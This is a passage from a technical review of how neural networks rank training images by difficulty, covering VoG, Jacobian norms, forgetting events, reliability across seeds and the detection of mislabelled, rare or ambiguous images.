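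*GrokAlign* (2025) adds the Frobenius norm at the training examples to the loss, approximating it to save time, in order to influence grokking, where a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training set. Lowering the norms made grokking happen sooner, and keeping them high prevented it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares this method with two alternative penalties and shows that both also involve the Frobenius norm. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) shows that a training penalty based on adding noise to the input amounts to a penalty on the Frobenius norm. If a network used to score images was trained in one of these ways, the training method has probably changed the norms.

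*Neural Expansion* follows individual examples through training but doesn't rank them by difficulty. For a fully connected network on MNIST, it measures how far one can move from a training digit before the predicted class changes. The average distance rose from about 7 after the first epoch to 11.5 after the fiftieth, in the paper's units. The distance grew in the directions where the network was least sensitive and shrank in those where it was most sensitive. A single Jacobian norm per image can't show both changes, because the sensitive directions dominate the sum of squares.

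### How the Jacobian norm relates to VoG

VoG and the logit Jacobian norm use the same input gradients, and a simple identity connects them. For one logit, let $g_t$ be the input gradient at checkpoint $t$, $\bar g$ its mean over the $K$ checkpoints, and $V_i$ the variance at pixel $i$. At each pixel, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Adding up the pixels gives

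$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\|g_t\|^2 = \|\bar g\|^2 + \sum_i V_i$$

The raw VoG score is the last term divided by the number of pixels. For the two-pixel images in the previous section, where A's gradient kept its length but turned around and B's kept its direction but grew, the terms are:

| Image | Mean squared gradient norm | Squared norm of the mean gradient | Summed pixel variances |
|---|---|---|---|
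| A | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| B | 4.67 | 4 | 0.67 |

VoG discards the squared norm of the mean gradient, the part of the sensitivity that stays the same throughout training. This part is 11% of the total for A and 86% for B, so A has the higher VoG even though the network is more sensitive to B.

Summing the identity over all ten logits makes its left side the mean squared Jacobian norm over the checkpoints. VoG uses only one of the Jacobian's ten rows, and only the part of that row that varies across checkpoints. It also averages the colour channels first, which leaves at most a third of the squared gradient norm. An image with large gradients can therefore have a low raw VoG. The Jacobian norm at a single checkpoint, by contrast, does not measure any change during training.

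The two scores can still produce similar rankings, for different reasons. If every image's gradient keeps its direction and grows by the same factors during training, as B's does, the variance is a fixed share of the mean squared norm (one seventh for B's growth), and both quantities rank the images of a class identically. If instead the gradients at different checkpoints are unrelated, their mean is small, so most of the squared norm is variance and the rankings are again almost the same. The rankings differ only to the extent that some images have steadier gradients than others. Khromov and Singh observed growth in logit norms, which suggests that VoG computed over the whole of training partly measures how large the gradients have become.

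VoG uses logits, so it also lacks the factor $p(1-p)$ and doesn't automatically give confident mistakes a low score. The gradients computed for VoG are enough to calculate both terms on the right side of the identity, so reporting the squared norm of the mean gradient next to the variance would take no extra backward passes. It would also show whether a high score comes from a large gradient or an unstable one.

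## How far the scores agree and how stable they are

Two difficulty scores can disagree because they measure different things, because they come from different networks, or because one of them varies between training runs. Telling these causes apart requires training one network many times and computing every score on each run. Kwok and colleagues did this with 40 runs of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

They computed eight scores per run. Five track the network's outputs during training: average loss, cumulative accuracy, forgetting events, the point from which the network always classifies the image correctly, and average margin (here the probability of the labelled class minus the highest other probability). Two are computed at epoch 20: GraNd and its approximation, the length of the error vector. The eighth is VoG. They added two CIFAR-10 scores published by earlier researchers. Ensemble agreement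 measures how far the outputs of several trained networks diverge. Holdout retraining measures how much a trained network's output for an image changes after further training on data that exclude the image.

### One ranking behind most of the scores

Kwok and colleagues averaged their own eight scores over the 40 runs, then compared all ten rankings of the training images. Every rank correlation was above 0.6, most of them well above. The lowest involved ensemble agreement, which is computed from other networks.

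They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between images, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component held about 85% of the variation and gave all ten scores almost equal weight. If the scores were uncorrelated, each component would hold about 10%. If every pair of scores had the same correlation $r$, the first component would hold $(1+9r)/10$ of the variation, so 85% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.83.

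Kwok and colleagues conclude that the scores share a common notion of difficulty, but their choice of scores favors that conclusion. Six of the ten are functions of the probabilities that the network gives a training image, and GraNd closely follows one of those six. Only VoG uses input gradients. If they had included more scores based on input gradients, the first component might have explained less than 85% of the variance.

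VoG, forgetting, ensemble agreement and holdout retraining each added its own direction, and together these four directions held about 10% of the variation. If the four shared it equally, about a quarter of each score's variation would be its own. For ensemble agreement and holdout retraining, the cause may simply be the different networks. Forgetting counts have many ties among easy images and ignore how late the network learned an image. VoG's direction could come from its use of pixels or from the choice of checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues computed VoG over all of training, including the early phase, when high VoG can mark easy images. VoG from late checkpoints might agree better with the other scores.

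All of this concerns training images. Baldock and colleagues, among others, found that an image's difficulty can differ when it is held out of training. Kwok and colleagues suggest that this held-out difficulty is a second shared direction that their experiment could not detect.

The Jacobian norm was not among the ten scores, and nobody seems to have added it since. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) lists 18 methods for finding hard examples, including VoG and forgetting, but not the Jacobian norm. Khromov and Singh found a near-zero correlation between the Jacobian norm of the logits and the loss, which suggests that this norm would form a separate component, while the Jacobian norm of the softmax outputs might belong to the common one. Checkpoints from a few dozen runs would be enough to test this.

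### How far an image moves between seeds

The correlations above compare averages over 40 runs. Because few people train a network that many times, Kwok and colleagues also compared pairs of averages over five runs each. The median shift in an image's rank between the two averages was 3 to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places on CIFAR-10. The upper end of the 95% interval for these shifts was 10 to 40% of the dataset, or up to 20,000 places on CIFAR-10.

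They also split the images into an easy and a hard half. Between 5 and 20% of the images moved to the other half when the ranking came from five other runs, compared with 50% for two random splits. Someone who discards the easier half of CIFAR-10 to save computation would decide differently about 2,500 to 10,000 images after retraining, even when using five runs for each ranking.

For most scores, the values of hard images vary more from run to run than those of easy images, but they are also further apart. Easy images have such similar values that even a small change can move one past thousands of others in the ranking. Kwok and colleagues found that, under every score, most images had inconsistent ranks.

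### Reliability

The usual way to put a number on this instability comes from psychology, where test scores also vary from one sitting to the next. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply it to scores from neural networks. They treat an image's score in one run as a target value, the average over all possible seeds, plus noise from that particular seed. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the target values across images and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The reliability of a single run is

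$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the reliability of an average over $K$ runs follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

If the noise is as large as the real differences between images, a single run has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.83. The correlation between two runs of the same score directly estimates the single-run reliability, $\rho_1$.

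Li and Ni trained ResNet-18 with eight seeds on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed the length of the error vector at epoch 10 and the dynamic uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the labelled class's probability over all epochs after the fifth. On CIFAR-100, seed noise made up 42% of the variance in error-vector length (reliability 0.58) and 16% of the variance in dynamic uncertainty (reliability 0.84).

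Toneva and colleagues found that forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 had an average correlation of 0.892 between single seeds and 0.976 between two sets of five seeds. The second figure matches what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the first.

Forgetting counts can be much less reliable than that. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on ImageNet continues training on a new, smaller dataset. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small on retinal scans in seven classes and on photographs of 200 bird species, training each network with ten seeds on each dataset. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.

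| Score | Training | Source | One run | Five runs, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-vector length | CIFAR-10 | Li and Ni | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Error-vector length | CIFAR-100 | Li and Ni | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Dynamic uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | Li and Ni | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | Li and Ni | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Forgetting events | CIFAR-10 | Toneva and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.98 |
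| Forgetting events | Fine-tuning | Daga and Ramu | 0.37–0.56 | 0.74–0.86 |
| First correct epoch | Fine-tuning | Daga and Ramu | 0.41–0.72 | 0.78–0.93 |

The two sets of forgetting results are not strictly comparable. Toneva and colleagues used ordinary correlation, which gives a lot of weight to a few images with very high counts, while Daga and Ramu used rank correlation. Fine-tuned networks also forget little. Depending on the network and dataset, 55 to 77% of the images stayed correct once the network first got them right, so these images all tie at zero forgetting events and only the rest can be ranked.

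The first version of the fine-tuning study concluded that forgetting is not reproducible at all, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. These low values came from a bug. Each new seed also changed which training images were selected and their order, but the code compared runs row by row, so it usually compared different images. When Daga and Ramu matched the images by file name, the same runs gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. They recommend checking the code by correlating a run with itself, which must return exactly 1.

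The reliabilities are consistent with the shifts that Kwok and colleagues measured. If scores are normally distributed, two rankings with correlation $r$ place a share $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the images in opposite halves. A share of 5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 between the five-run averages, and 20% to 0.81. By the Spearman–Brown formula, these correlations imply single-run reliabilities of about 0.94 and 0.46, and all the CIFAR results in the table lie between these values.

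In the table, dynamic uncertainty, which covers most of training, is more reliable than the error-vector length from a single epoch. The Jacobian norm also comes from a single checkpoint, so it may be among the noisier scores, but there is no published reliability figure for it.

### Correlations between noisy scores

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. If the target values have correlation $r^*$ and the noise in the two scores is independent, the observed correlation is on average about

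$$r_{\text{obs}} \approx r^*\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

where $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the two reliabilities. Two scores with $r^* = 0.9$ and reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.84 would have an observed correlation of only 0.63.

This is close to what Li and Ni found on CIFAR-100. Across the 50,000 training images, the error-vector length from one seed and dynamic uncertainty from another correlated at 0.64. Correcting for noise raised the correlation to 0.88, so the two scores rank the images much more similarly than a single pair of runs suggests. There is no ground truth to check 0.88 against, but other ways of dividing up the seeds, and another estimator, gave values between 0.89 and 0.98.

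The formula also gives a lower limit for the reliability of learning speed. Since $r^*$ and $\rho_Y$ can't exceed 1, $\rho_X$ must be at least $r_{\text{obs}}^2$. The rank correlation between cumulative confidence and the C-score peaked at about 0.9, so the reliability of cumulative confidence at the best epoch must be at least about 0.81. This limit is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

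Spearman's standard 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X\rho_Y}$, where $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. It works for large samples with well-measured reliabilities but can fail badly otherwise. Li and Ni applied it within each CIFAR-100 class, using about 500 images and averages over two seeds. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

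One cause of corrected correlations above 1 is division by a number close to zero. Estimated reliabilities can be tiny or negative when two runs disagree about each image as much as the images differ from one another. With estimated reliabilities of 0.04 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 2.1. Another cause is that both scores came from the same two seeds. When an image happens to go badly in one run, both of its scores can rise. On CIFAR-100 the noise in the two scores from one seed had a correlation of 0.28, which raises the observed correlation before the division.

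Using separate seeds removes the shared noise, but the correction can still divide by a number close to zero. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error of the textbook correction is still infinite. Their rule corrects the correlation only if a test shows that both reliabilities are clearly above zero. It then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In the 100 classes, the rule always gave a correlation between −1 and 1, and it left three classes uncorrected. In simulations with 500 examples, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 examples and low reliability, it usually left the correlation uncorrected, so it did not reduce the error.

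Noise between runs matters little for the averages that Kwok and colleagues compared, because even a score with a single-run reliability of 0.55 reaches 0.98 when averaged over 40 runs. Noise therefore can't explain a correlation as low as 0.6, and the disagreement must come from the scores themselves or from the different networks used to compute them.

Averaging different scores from the same run is a poor substitute for averaging over runs. Kwok and colleagues used the first principal component of the scores as a score and found that its rankings changed between runs about as much as those of a typical single score. They take this as a sign that the variation outside the first component is independent between scores, but it seems more likely that scores from one run share much of their noise, because independent noise would partly cancel. Averaging eight scores of the same quantity, each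 with a reliability of 0.55 and independent noise, would give a reliability of about 0.91. Their own results also suggest shared noise, since closely related pairs, such as loss and accuracy, predicted each other better within one run than when one of the two was replaced by its average over 40 runs. The composite score in *Anatomy of a failure* may therefore be no more stable than its components unless it also averages over seeds.

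### The reported stability of VoG

Agarwal and colleagues describe VoG as very stable. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks from different starting weights, computed the standard deviation of each image's VoG across the ten, and averaged it over the 50,000 images. The average was 3.81 × 10⁻⁹, which they call negligible. The same calculation gave 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ on CIFAR-100, and 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for five CIFAR-10 networks trained with different minibatch sizes.

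These numbers measure $\sigma$, but reliability also depends on $\tau$, the spread between images, which Agarwal and colleagues do not report alongside them. If the target scores have a standard deviation of 3.81 × 10⁻⁸, ten times the noise, the reliability is 0.99 and the ranking hardly changes. If their standard deviation equals the noise, 3.81 × 10⁻⁹, the reliability is 0.5, and if it is a third of the noise, the reliability is 0.1. Changing a score's units can scale $\sigma$ by any factor without changing the ranking.

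The figure almost certainly refers to raw scores, which are averages of squared changes in single-pixel slopes and can be tiny. Class-normalised scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. On that scale, a typical deviation of 3.81 × 10⁻⁹ would mean that scores from independently trained networks agreed more closely than the 32-bit numbers usually used to store them can represent, since those numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart near 0.5. A difference in units would also explain why the deviation on CIFAR-100 is 2,500 times as large as on CIFAR-10, since VoG is unlikely to be that much less stable there.

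They also compared five CIFAR-10 networks and found that the error rate rose with VoG in a similar way in each. This helps show whether VoG will predict errors after retraining, but it doesn't establish that the same images get the highest scores each time. Two networks can have the same error rate in their highest-scoring tenth even if the images in it are entirely different.

Kwok and colleagues found that most images have inconsistent ranks under difficulty scores, including VoG. A rank correlation between VoG scores from two seeds would show how stable VoG is, and it takes only one additional training run.

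### Architecture

Changing the architecture affects image scores more than seed noise alone does. Kwok and colleagues trained 20 runs each of wider, narrower, deeper and shallower variants of ResNet and of VGG, an older convolutional network without ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. For every image, they tested whether its average score differed between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. The method comes from genetics, where researchers test gene variants one at a time for a link to a disease. Many images' scores differed significantly. Switching from ResNet to VGG had a larger effect than making a ResNet deeper, while the difference in the number of weights explained little.

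Kwok and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 using the scores of the eight most sensitive images. They trained it on 20 runs and tested it on 20 others. For most scores, the classifier made no mistakes. It did worse with eight random images and no better than chance with the eight least sensitive ones. The sensitive images also looked harder.

Eight images can be enough to tell the architectures apart even if no image's score changes much. Suppose each image's score differs between the architectures by two standard deviations of its run-to-run noise, and the noise is independent across images. The difference in the average over the eight images is then 5.7 standard deviations of that average's noise, and a cut-off halfway between the architectures misclassifies about 0.2% of runs. The experiment therefore shows that some images' scores shift in a consistent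 direction, but it doesn't measure how different the complete rankings are.

Daga and Ramu did measure this, though for fine-tuning. They fitted a forgetting rate to each image's record. The fit is poor, because networks usually relearn an image soon after forgetting it, so the rate is best read as a rough measure of how fragile the image is. The table gives rank correlations between runs:

| Dataset | Two ResNet-18 runs | Two DeiT-Small runs | One run of each |
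|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The first two columns estimate reliability, so the correction for noise applies. The textbook formula is fairly safe here because there are thousands of bird photographs, more than a thousand scans, and reliabilities well above zero. It gives a correlation between the architectures of 0.59 on the scans and 0.48 on the birds. So much of the apparent disagreement is noise, but a convolutional network and a transformer would still rank the images quite differently however many runs were averaged.

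Part of the difference could come from the training recipe. DeiT-Small stopped earlier in most runs, so it had fewer epochs in which to forget images. Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length, and the gap remained. On the birds, the two networks also used different minibatch sizes, which Daga and Ramu could not correct for. The two networks agreed most on the most fragile images. On the retinal scans, the overlap between their most fragile tenths was 5.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap between their most fragile halves was 1.25 times chance.

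Jiang and colleagues' C-scores from different convolutional architectures agreed much more closely than this. Those scores average over so many networks that they contain almost no seed noise, and the architectures were more alike.

### Drift during a single run

Difficulty can also change within a run as the model learns. An image that is hard at epoch 5 may be easy at epoch 50, so a ranking computed once may be out of date later in training.

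In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked a language model's success rate on individual problems as it learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, the model learns little, so researchers often try to choose problems of medium difficulty. At 14 points during training, Li and colleagues had the model answer the same 1,495 problems 32 times each.

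The rank correlation with the initial success rates was 0.93 at step 100, 0.85 at step 500, 0.84 at step 1,000 and 0.81 at the final step, 7,473, so most of the reordering happened early. The overall ranking remained fairly stable, but only 56 of the 270 problems in the initial medium group, with success rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, were still in that range at the end.

Some of this movement is sampling noise. A success rate estimated from 32 answers has a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, so a problem near the edge of the medium range can leave it without any change in the model. By step 100, 41% of the medium problems had left the range. The model had probably changed little by then, so the correlation of 0.93 at step 100 may be close to what two measurements of the same model would give. If 0.93 is the reliability of both measurements, correcting for noise raises the final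 correlation from 0.81 to about 0.87, so noise doesn't explain all of the change in order.

Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once, counting only changes of at least 12.5 points. That threshold is no more than one standard deviation of the difference between two noisy estimates for a problem of medium difficulty. With a threshold of 25 points, only 5% reversed. Most of the reversals could therefore be noise.

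An outdated ranking can still be useful. In the same study, training on the problems from easy to hard, in an order fixed beforehand, gave an average test accuracy of 65.2% over three seeds, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The ranking was clearly out of date by step 5,500, when the model solved the next 500 problems 56% of the time rather than the 40% initially estimated.

An image's difficulty early in one run also predicts its difficulty in another. Daga and Ramu recorded each image's loss after five epochs of fine-tuning, during which only the last layer was trained. This loss had a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.43 with the image's forgetting rate in a different run. The forgetting rate from a complete run was only slightly more predictive, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. The early loss may be less noisy than a record of rare forgetting events, which would make up for the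 missing epochs.

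## Wrong labels, rare cases and ambiguous images among the hard examples

Even a perfectly stable difficulty ranking does not show why the top-ranked images are hard, and the right response depends on the reason. An auditor should correct a wrong label but keep a rare image whose label is correct, and perhaps collect more like it. An ambiguous photograph may have no single right label.

The training data alone can't always show whether a hard image is mislabeled, rare or ambiguous. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four situations by how many similar examples the dataset contains and whether their labels agree. If there are many and they all have one label, a similar example with a different label is almost certainly mislabeled. If there are many and the labels split evenly between two classes, neither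 label is an error. If there are few and they agree, the shared label is probably right, though a small sample can mislead. If there are few and they disagree, a mislabeled example looks the same as a rare but informative one, and George and colleagues expect detection methods to fail without further assumptions.

Their definition of a wrong label can also include correct labels for rare cases. They call a label wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below some threshold. Suppose 99% of the cases that look like a given image belong to one class and 1% to another. With a threshold of 5%, a correctly labelled member of the second class counts as mislabelled. They accept this when the aim is to predict common cases well, but warn that the definition is poorly suited to fairness questions.

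### Two tests with planted errors

The simplest way to test whether a score detects wrong labels is to change some labels and check whether those images are scored as hard. Jiang and colleagues gave a random 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, then ranked all the images by cumulative accuracy and by cumulative confidence. More than 95% of the images in the hardest quarter had corrupted labels, compared with an expected 25% in a random quarter. Because that quarter was as large as the corrupted set, it also contained more than 95% of the corrupted images.

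Learning speed is good at finding wrong labels because other images don't help the network learn a random label. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network first assigned the relabelled images to their original classes and only later began to learn the random labels. By then its predictions have contradicted an image's new label for many epochs, which keeps the image's average score over training low.

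Jiang and colleagues also tried forgetting events and the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an image is from its neighbours inside the network, but neither was competitive. A network that learns a wrong label near the end of training has little time left to forget it, so the image can have as few forgetting events as an easy one. The local outlier factor ignores labels, so a truck labelled "frog" may look normal if its neighbours are other trucks.

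Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test for VoG. They shuffled 20% of the training labels, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and compared the VoG scores of the 10,000 images with shuffled labels and the 40,000 others. The standardised difference in the last column is the gap between the two means, divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\sqrt{(N_1\sigma_1^2+N_2\sigma_2^2)/(N_1+N_2)}}$$

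| Dataset | Mean VoG, original labels (standard deviation) | Mean VoG, shuffled labels (standard deviation) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.85 (0.75) | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.82 (0.71) | 0.54 |

The difference is statistically significant on both datasets (p < 0.001), and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VoG can distinguish memorised examples from the rest. But they tested only whether the two averages differ. With 50,000 images, the averages are so precise that the gap of 0.23 on CIFAR-10 is 29 times its standard error. A gap of only 0.026 would also have given p < 0.001.

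The VoG scores of images with shuffled and original labels overlap heavily, so VoG often cannot tell which individual images have shuffled labels. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random image with a shuffled label has a higher VoG than a random image with its original label about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% by chance. About a third of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with the highest VoG would have shuffled labels, compared with a fifth of a random sample. Learning speed did far better in the other test.

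The two tests are not strictly comparable because the networks and the shares of changed labels differ. Shuffling also leaves some labels correct by chance, about a tenth of them on CIFAR-10, which slightly reduces the measured gap. VoG computed from late checkpoints might do better than VoG computed over all of training.

It is also unclear which version of VoG was used. Class-normalised scores average zero over the training set, but these scores average 0.67 on CIFAR-10. The absolute values of class-normalised scores would have a mean square of exactly 1, but the mean square here is 0.80. If these are raw scores, normalising them could change the overlap.

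Researchers still use VoG to find label errors. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) trains a network to outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images. It computes VoG over the last five epochs and flags any image whose score exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the scores are normally distributed, this outlier rule flags about 0.35% of the images even when every label is correct, and it flags more if the scores have a long upper tail. The rule could flag an unusual heart with a correct outline as easily as a normal heart with a wrong one.

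### Removing the hardest images

Real label errors are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. Jiang and colleagues studied them indirectly in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. They removed the images with the lowest C-scores, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

Test performance improved at first as they removed more images, but fell once they had removed about 10,000. Their explanation is that the images with the very lowest scores are mostly mislabelled digits, which don't help the network, while those with the next lowest scores are mostly rare but correctly labelled digits, which do help it.

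The experiment shows that one end of a difficulty ranking can contain both harmful and useful images, but it doesn't give a threshold that separates them. Performance peaks when removing the next batch of images would help as much as it hurts, and that batch can still contain both kinds. Finding the peak also requires retraining the network for each candidate threshold.

On CIFAR-10, removing the images with the lowest C-scores was no better than removing random ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of wrong labels. Seedat and colleagues put the share of mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 below 0.5%, which would be fewer than 250 training images. Even if all of them were at the bottom of the ranking, removing the lowest 10,000 images would discard at least 9,750 correctly labelled ones. Discarding the hardest images is therefore a sensible way to clean a dataset only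 if there is already reason to think that many of its labels are wrong.

### Prediction depth and three kinds of difficulty

Two numbers can narrow down why an image is difficult, though one alone can't identify the reason. Baldock and colleagues measure an image's prediction depth twice, once with the image in the training set and once with it held out.

To compute prediction depth, they place a simple classifier, or probe, at the input, after several layers and at the output. Each probe finds the 30 training images whose representations at that point are closest to the image's own, and returns their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer. In these invented examples, the final answer is "bird" each time:

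| Image | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Output | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | 0 |
| Q | ship | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | 1 |
| R | airplane | bird | airplane | airplane | bird | bird | 4 |

The rule has the same form as the learned iteration, but uses layers instead of epochs. It compares the probes' predictions with the network's prediction, not the label, so it also works for unlabelled images.

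The two measurements differ because the network's final answer for an image can depend on whether it was trained on that image. For a training image, the answer is nearly always the given label, because the network has fitted it, and the depth shows how hard it is to connect the image with others of that class. For a held-out image, the answer is the class the image most resembles, and the depth shows how clear the resemblance is.

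| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Baldock and colleagues' name | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Typical members of the class |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Wrong labels, misleading pictures |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Images that resemble two classes |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear or corrupted photographs, rare subgroups |

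The scheme separates wrong labels from rare subgroups, which a single ranking often mixes together, but not from correct labels on misleading pictures. A bird in flight that networks misclassify as an airplane ends up in the same row as an airplane mislabelled "bird", and a person has to look at the pictures to tell them apart.

Prediction depth takes more computation to measure than learning speed. One network is enough to measure an image's depth when the image is in the training set, but measuring its held-out depth requires networks that were not trained on it. For each image, this was true of about 25 of the 250 networks that Baldock and colleagues trained.

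Held-out predictions contain some of the same information even without the probes. Baldock and colleagues define the consensus class as the most common answer among networks that did not train on the image, and the consensus-consistency as the share of networks that give it. If nine of ten such networks classify a photograph labelled "bird" as "airplane" and one as "bird", the image has a consistency score of 0.1 and a consensus-consistency of 0.9, so it probably looks like a different class. If four answer "cat", three "frog" and three "bird", the values are 0.3 and 0.4, which points to an ambiguous image. Both images would be near the bottom of a ranking by C-score, because the C-score procedure records only whether each answer was right. Storing the answers themselves would be enough to distinguish them.

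The type of difficulty can also affect how best to classify an image. For images in the third row of the table, the early layers tend to favour the correct class, and the later layers switch to another. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description and replaced the network's prediction with that of the probe at layer 4. Accuracy rose from 25% to 98%. These images are the most extreme cases, and finding them required the depth in training, which depends on the label, so the method can't be used on a new image whose label is unknown.

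### A benchmark of thirteen scores

Most papers that introduce a difficulty score either test it on only one kind of hard image or don't measure detection at all. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores, including VoG, forgetting and GraNd, on hard examples they created. They mainly used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two network architectures and three seeds. In total, they covered more than 14,000 combinations of score, dataset, architecture, type of hard example and proportion of hard examples.

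Their hard examples fall into three groups. The first is images with wrong labels. The errors can be uniform, where every wrong class is equally likely, or depend on the class or the image, so that an automobile is mislabeled as a truck more often than as a frog. The second is images from outside the distribution, such as photographs with added noise or altered texture, or CIFAR-10 photographs among the MNIST digits. The third is atypical images, which they made by shifting a picture so that part of it is cut off or by enlarging it to twice its size.

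Uniformly random wrong labels and completely foreign images were much easier to detect than image-specific wrong labels and atypical images. The label-noise tests on CIFAR-10 used random labels, but human annotators are more likely to confuse similar classes. A 95% detection rate on random labels is therefore likely too optimistic for real label errors.

The best general-purpose scores were three that average the network's confidence or margin over training. Data Maps and Data-IQ rank hard examples mainly by the average softmax probability of the labelled class, which is the same as cumulative confidence. The area under the margin averages the gap between the labelled class's logit and the highest other logit. So a version of learning speed did best overall, although Seedat and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between scores of the same family.

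Seedat and colleagues place VoG in the gradient family, together with GraNd. Gradient scores did well when there were few hard examples but fell behind simpler scores that need less compute when there were many. All the scores did worse as the share of hard examples grew, and Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when that share is low.

When Seedat and colleagues retrained the benchmark's networks on the same data with a new seed, the rankings agreed best for scores based on outputs (probabilities, margins or losses) and for the distance from an image to the centre of its class. They agreed less for the other scores, including VoG, which conflicts with the description of VoG as very stable. But the networks trained for only 10 or 20 epochs, and the formula for VoG in the benchmark paper takes the square root of the whole variance, so its VoG scores may rank images differently from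 the published ones.

Distance to the class centre was very good at detecting image-specific wrong labels, as one might expect, because an automobile labelled "truck" still lies near the other automobiles. Seedat and colleagues nevertheless recommend distance-based scores mainly for changes in the images themselves. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the result unless it refers to wrong labels in general.

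The benchmark counts every enlarged or shifted image as hard, but nobody checked whether the network had trouble with these atypical images. A truck at twice its normal size may still be easy to recognize, and a score that ranks it as easy loses points even though the ranking may be correct. This could explain some of the apparent difficulty of detecting atypical images.

The benchmark tests whether a score separates one known kind of hard example from ordinary ones, not whether it can tell two kinds of hard example apart. In one additional experiment, the same images had both noise and wrong labels, and the scores that did well on each problem alone also did well on the combination. Seedat and colleagues state that the scores cannot reveal which type of hardness a dataset contains.

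### Disagreement over time

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, try to separate mislabelled images from those that are hard but correctly labelled. They start with entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probabilities over many classes. On medical images, entropy fell steadily during training for most correctly labelled images, but stayed high for mislabelled ones and some correctly labelled ones. They show two photographs of moles, one correctly labelled and one mislabelled as melanoma, whose entropy curves are nearly indistinguishable.

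The two kinds of image differ in whether the network's prediction agrees with the label. For the mislabelled images, the prediction disagreed with the label almost throughout training. For hard but correctly labelled images, it disagreed at some times and agreed at others. Li and colleagues therefore give the entropy $H_t$ at epoch $t$ a positive sign if the prediction matches the label and a negative sign if it does not, and add up the results:

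$$\text{SEI} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t H_t, \qquad s_t = \pm 1$$

Here are three images over four epochs, with invented entropies:

| Image | Signed entropy at each epoch | Sum without signs | SEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.9, +0.4, +0.2, +0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hard, correct label | −0.9, −0.8, +0.7, +0.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong label | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

The signs separate the last two images, which entropy alone cannot do. But cumulative accuracy also records these signs, and would give the images 1, 0.5 and 0. Weighting each epoch by its entropy can be a disadvantage. If a network gives another class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest over the remaining nine, the entropy is only 0.08, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two classes. A confident disagreement with the label therefore counts about a ninth as much as an uncertain one, although it is stronger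 evidence that the label is wrong. The softmax Jacobian norm has the same weakness, but cumulative confidence does not, because it is lowest for images that the network confidently assigns to another class.

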